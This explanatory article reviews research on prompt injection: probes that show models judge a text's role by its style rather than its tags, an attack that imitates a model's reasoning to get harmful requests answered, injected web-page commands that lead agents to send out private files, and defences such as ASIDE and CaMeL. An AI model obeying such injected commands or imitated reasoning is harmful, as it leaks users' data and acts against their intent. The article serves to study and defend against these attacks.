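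To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put each passage once in each of five tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). A probe that used only the wording would therefore be right one time in five. In real conversations, text in user tags usually looks like a question or a request, so a probe trained on them could score well by recognising requests and ignoring the tags. The researchers also added filler text so that a token's position wouldn't reveal its tag.

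Style therefore doesn't help the probe during training, but it can still affect the probe's output afterwards. If a model represents "this is in reasoning tags" and "this sounds like reasoning" in overlapping ways, a probe trained to detect the first will also respond to the second.

### Changing the tags and keeping the words

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using a short conversation about growing tomatoes. They ran the conversation with the correct tags, without any tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as its original role.

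| Tags | Model's reasoning | User's messages | Model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

Removing the tags made almost no difference. The reasoning in the last row should have registered as user text, but its average Userness was 2 percent.

This was one conversation and one model. A larger test used 200 conversations and four models. It put the users' messages in tool tags, where a command also appears when an attacker writes it into a web page that the model reads.

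| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The way the text was written affected Userness far more than the tool tags did, though the tags lowered it by 3 to 12 points. If the tags determined Userness, the last column would be close to zero.

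Position seems to have a similar influence on system messages. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100 percent as system text, and the score fell almost steadily at later positions. A correctly tagged system message that began at the 100th token scored only 5 percent. Ye and colleagues think this explains why long system messages lose their priority.

Their conclusion that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model goes further than their measurements. A probe reads one set of directions in the model's internal values, and the model may keep information about the tags in others. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish instructions from data directly, on prompts chosen so that individual words gave few clues. In ordinary models, these probes became reliable after several layers. So at least some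 models represent the distinction, and the problem may be that they don't use it consistently to determine which text to follow. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) likewise claims that models trained on tagged conversations give more weight to system and user text than to tool output.

### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether confusion about roles leads to obedience. They designed an attack in which text in a user message or web page imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model acts on a conclusion the attacker wrote. Across six OpenAI models from 2025, the attack succeeded on about 60 percent of 313 harmful requests. The rate was between 17 and 52 percent for the three GPT-5 models and above 80 percent for the other three. The requests alone and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 percent of the time.

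To test whether style caused the effect, Ye and colleagues had another model reword the imitated reasoning, keeping its argument but removing the phrasing typical of the target model. Success fell from 61 to 10 percent, and CoTness in gpt-oss-20b fell from 79 to 29 percent. How convincing the argument was evidently made little difference, since absurd justifications in the original style succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for plausible ones.

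Smaller changes had smaller effects. Normalising only the sentence structure reduced success to 26 percent, and replacing a single two-word phrase reduced it to 42 percent. The paper reports these figures for gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere it gives a success rate above 80 percent for that model, so some of the figures may be averages over several models.

CoTness also predicted which attacks would work. When Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by CoTness, the success rate rose from 9 percent in the lowest group to 90 percent in the highest. This result partly repeats the causal test, because half of the attempts were the reworded ones, which had low CoTness and usually failed.

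The prediction test with agents is more informative. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. Ye and colleagues put the same command in 212 different framings, some claiming that it came from the user, the assistant or a tool. They measured the Userness of the command alone, before the agent produced any output. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest Userness to 70 percent in the group with the highest.

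Perhaps some framings both raise Userness and work better for another reason. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that also included the role each framing claimed:

log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if it claims to be the user) − 0.64 (if it claims to be a tool)

When text is framed as coming from the assistant, the success rate is about 10 percent at a Userness of 0 and 70 percent at 0.5. Userness therefore predicts success even among framings that use the same role, though other differences between those framings could also contribute.

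All 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, the model most vulnerable to ordinary injections. In a separate test with 100 web pages, a plain injected command succeeded 26 percent of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 0 to 2 percent of the time against the other models. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent for every model. The trials therefore reveal more about a model that often obeys injected text than about the rare failures of models that usually resist it.

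The probes also need a model's internal values, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on the four open models in the table above, which have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They had to infer role confusion in GPT-5 and o4-mini from the models' behaviour. The attack on harmful requests also worked 74 to 92 percent of the time on models from three other developers, which suggests the weakness isn't specific to OpenAI's training.

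### An outside test of the probes

Gupta and Tembey (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026) adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and compared them with other ways of detecting injections from internal values. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless inputs, and separated the attacks the model obeyed from those it didn't. The table gives the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. A useless detector would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

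| Detector | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, not obeyed | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention to the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe trained to recognise injections | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe detected successful attacks better than unsuccessful ones, as expected if role confusion helps attacks succeed. A measure of how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task did even better. The third detector was better at catching unsuccessful attacks, probably because a blatant injection is easy for both the detector and the model to recognise. A company that tests such a detector mainly on failed attacks could overestimate how well it catches successful ones.

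This only partly supports Ye and colleagues. Gupta and Tembey, of Operant AI, measured how much the injected text resembled a system message, not a user's message, and they say their study isn't a strict reproduction. The successful attacks may also have differed from the others in length or wording.

### Memorised attacks or learned ranks

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising known attacks. They cite earlier work in which adaptive human attackers succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. They concede that further training will teach models to recognise imitated reasoning too, but expect attackers to find other methods.

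They also argue that this kind of defence makes models less useful. A model that can't distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation can protect itself only by relying less on all reasoning, including its own. Similarly, a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious may refuse when the user wants the upload.

OpenAI's later results are the best evidence on the other side. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions and generated new attacks against it during training. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent while helpfulness improved, so the model didn't just learn to refuse more. Some of the benchmarks contained attacks unlike those in training, and some came from human red-teamers, so a model that had only memorised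 attacks should have gained little on them.

But the model's nearly perfect result on OpenAI's own test of injections against agents is less reassuring, because that test uses a fixed set of attacks. ICML's hidden phrases also fit the memorisation account, since most frontier models usually obeyed that harmless instruction. A model that treated text in a document purely as data would have ignored it, just as it should ignore a harmful one. (A model may, however, give more authority to a file that the user uploads than to a web page it finds itself.)

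Memory and a true sense of roles are probably not the only possibilities. A model could also learn a general rule, for example that a command in a document is suspicious if it has nothing to do with the user's task. This rule would stop many new attacks even if the model had only a vague idea of where the text came from, but it would fail when the injected command resembled the task. Benchmark scores can't easily separate these possibilities. Running the role probes on a model before and after training on the hierarchy would help, because if the model has a real sense of roles, the probes should identify user-style text in tool tags as tool output.

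### Rotating the data

Zverev and colleagues propose ASIDE, a method that gives every data token a different starting vector from the one it would have in an instruction. This is possible because the software that assembles the input already separates the instruction from the data, such as the contents of an email. The model then doesn't have to infer each word's source from a distant tag.

It does so by rotation. The values in a token's vector form pairs, and for data tokens each pair turns by 90 degrees:

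(x, y) → (−y, x)

Suppose the vector for "delete" has only two values, (3, 1). The word keeps this vector in an instruction, but in a document the vector is rotated by 90 degrees to (−1, 3), with its length unchanged. Rotation also preserves the relations between words. If "erase" is (2, 1), it is at a distance of 1 from "delete", and it still is after both are rotated, when "erase" becomes (−1, 2). The model can therefore reuse much of what it has learned about word meanings, while the rotation marks the word as data from the first layer onwards. In a model with 4,096 values per token, the values are rotated in 2,048 pairs.

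The rotation depends on where the software got the text, so an attacker can't undo it by changing the wording. It adds no learned parameters, and a developer can add it to an existing model with some further training. Zverev and colleagues added it to six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, training them on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers and no examples of attacks. They compared these models with ordinary ones trained on the same examples. The ordinary models received special tokens and a written explanation to separate instructions from data.

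One test places an unrelated instruction either with the real instruction or in the data, and a model scores well if it follows the unrelated instruction only in the first case. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 points, depending on the model, mostly with little change in usefulness. On a benchmark of indirect injections, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 percent for injections in text and from 15.3 to 8.8 percent for injections in code. On two attack sets from another benchmark, the average rate fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on one and from 45 to 36 percent on the other.

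The improvement varied widely between models. In the last of these sets, nearly all of it came from Qwen 3 and Mistral. The other four models averaged about 50 percent with an ordinary design and 49 percent with ASIDE. ASIDE also helped less when the user was the attacker. Attack success fell by about 9 points on two benchmarks, by 3 on a third and not at all on a fourth.

Zverev and colleagues also showed that the rotation itself provided at least part of the protection. When they gave the injected words in a document their unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model followed the injected words almost twice as often. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them, was on average hardly better than the ordinary design. In models using that method, the difference between instructions and data was perfectly clear in the first layers but became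 less clear in later ones.

The experiments covered single exchanges with fairly small models. Long conversations are harder because the same text can be data at first and instructions later, as when a user asks for a summary of a recipe and then asks the assistant to follow it. The experiments also used fixed sets of attacks, so they didn't test ASIDE against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

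Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly 30 years. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type text that the database will run as a command. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command with a gap in it and the visitor's text separately. The database then uses the text only to fill the gap, whatever it contains.

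David C (2025) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that language models don't separate instructions from data. A database handles commands and values separately, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Training and markers can make an injection less likely to work, but David C thinks developers may never be able to rule it out.

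ASIDE is closer to a parameterised query than role tags are, because it marks every data token with a mark the attacker can't write. But parameterised queries stop a database from running the visitor's text at all, while ASIDE only makes a model less likely to follow an instruction in its data.

The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix such a program, but with a language model they should assume that the trick will sometimes work and use ordinary software to limit the consequences. One simple rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

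This rule can make an assistant much less useful. A stranger has no right to send messages from the user's account, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email can't send any either. It can summarise an invoice from a new supplier but not pay it, even if the user has asked for both.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to preserve more usefulness. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but it can't use tools or change the program.

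Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email. The privileged model writes a program with three steps: get the email, extract the address, and send the report. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, that instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files.

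An attacker could still change the address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, ordinary software that neither model can override checks these records against a policy. A policy could, for example, block an address that came from an email unless it is already among the user's contacts.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the defence CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and programming. It also reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences, including one that marks untrusted text for the model.

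Some of CaMeL's limitations come from its design rather than from the models' current abilities. A program written before anyone has read the email can't include steps that depend on what the email asks for. CaMeL therefore can't carry out "Do the things on Anna's list", even though that is a reasonable request from a user who trusts Anna. Someone also has to write the policies. A strict policy blocks legitimate work or makes the system repeatedly ask the user for permission, and a user who gets too many of these requests may start to approve them without reading.

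CaMeL also protects actions better than it protects answers. The quarantined model can still follow an instruction in the text it reads if the instruction affects only the answer it returns. If a reviewer asks such a system to assess a paper that contains a hidden request for praise, the review may be too favourable even though the program runs as planned and every tool call is legitimate.
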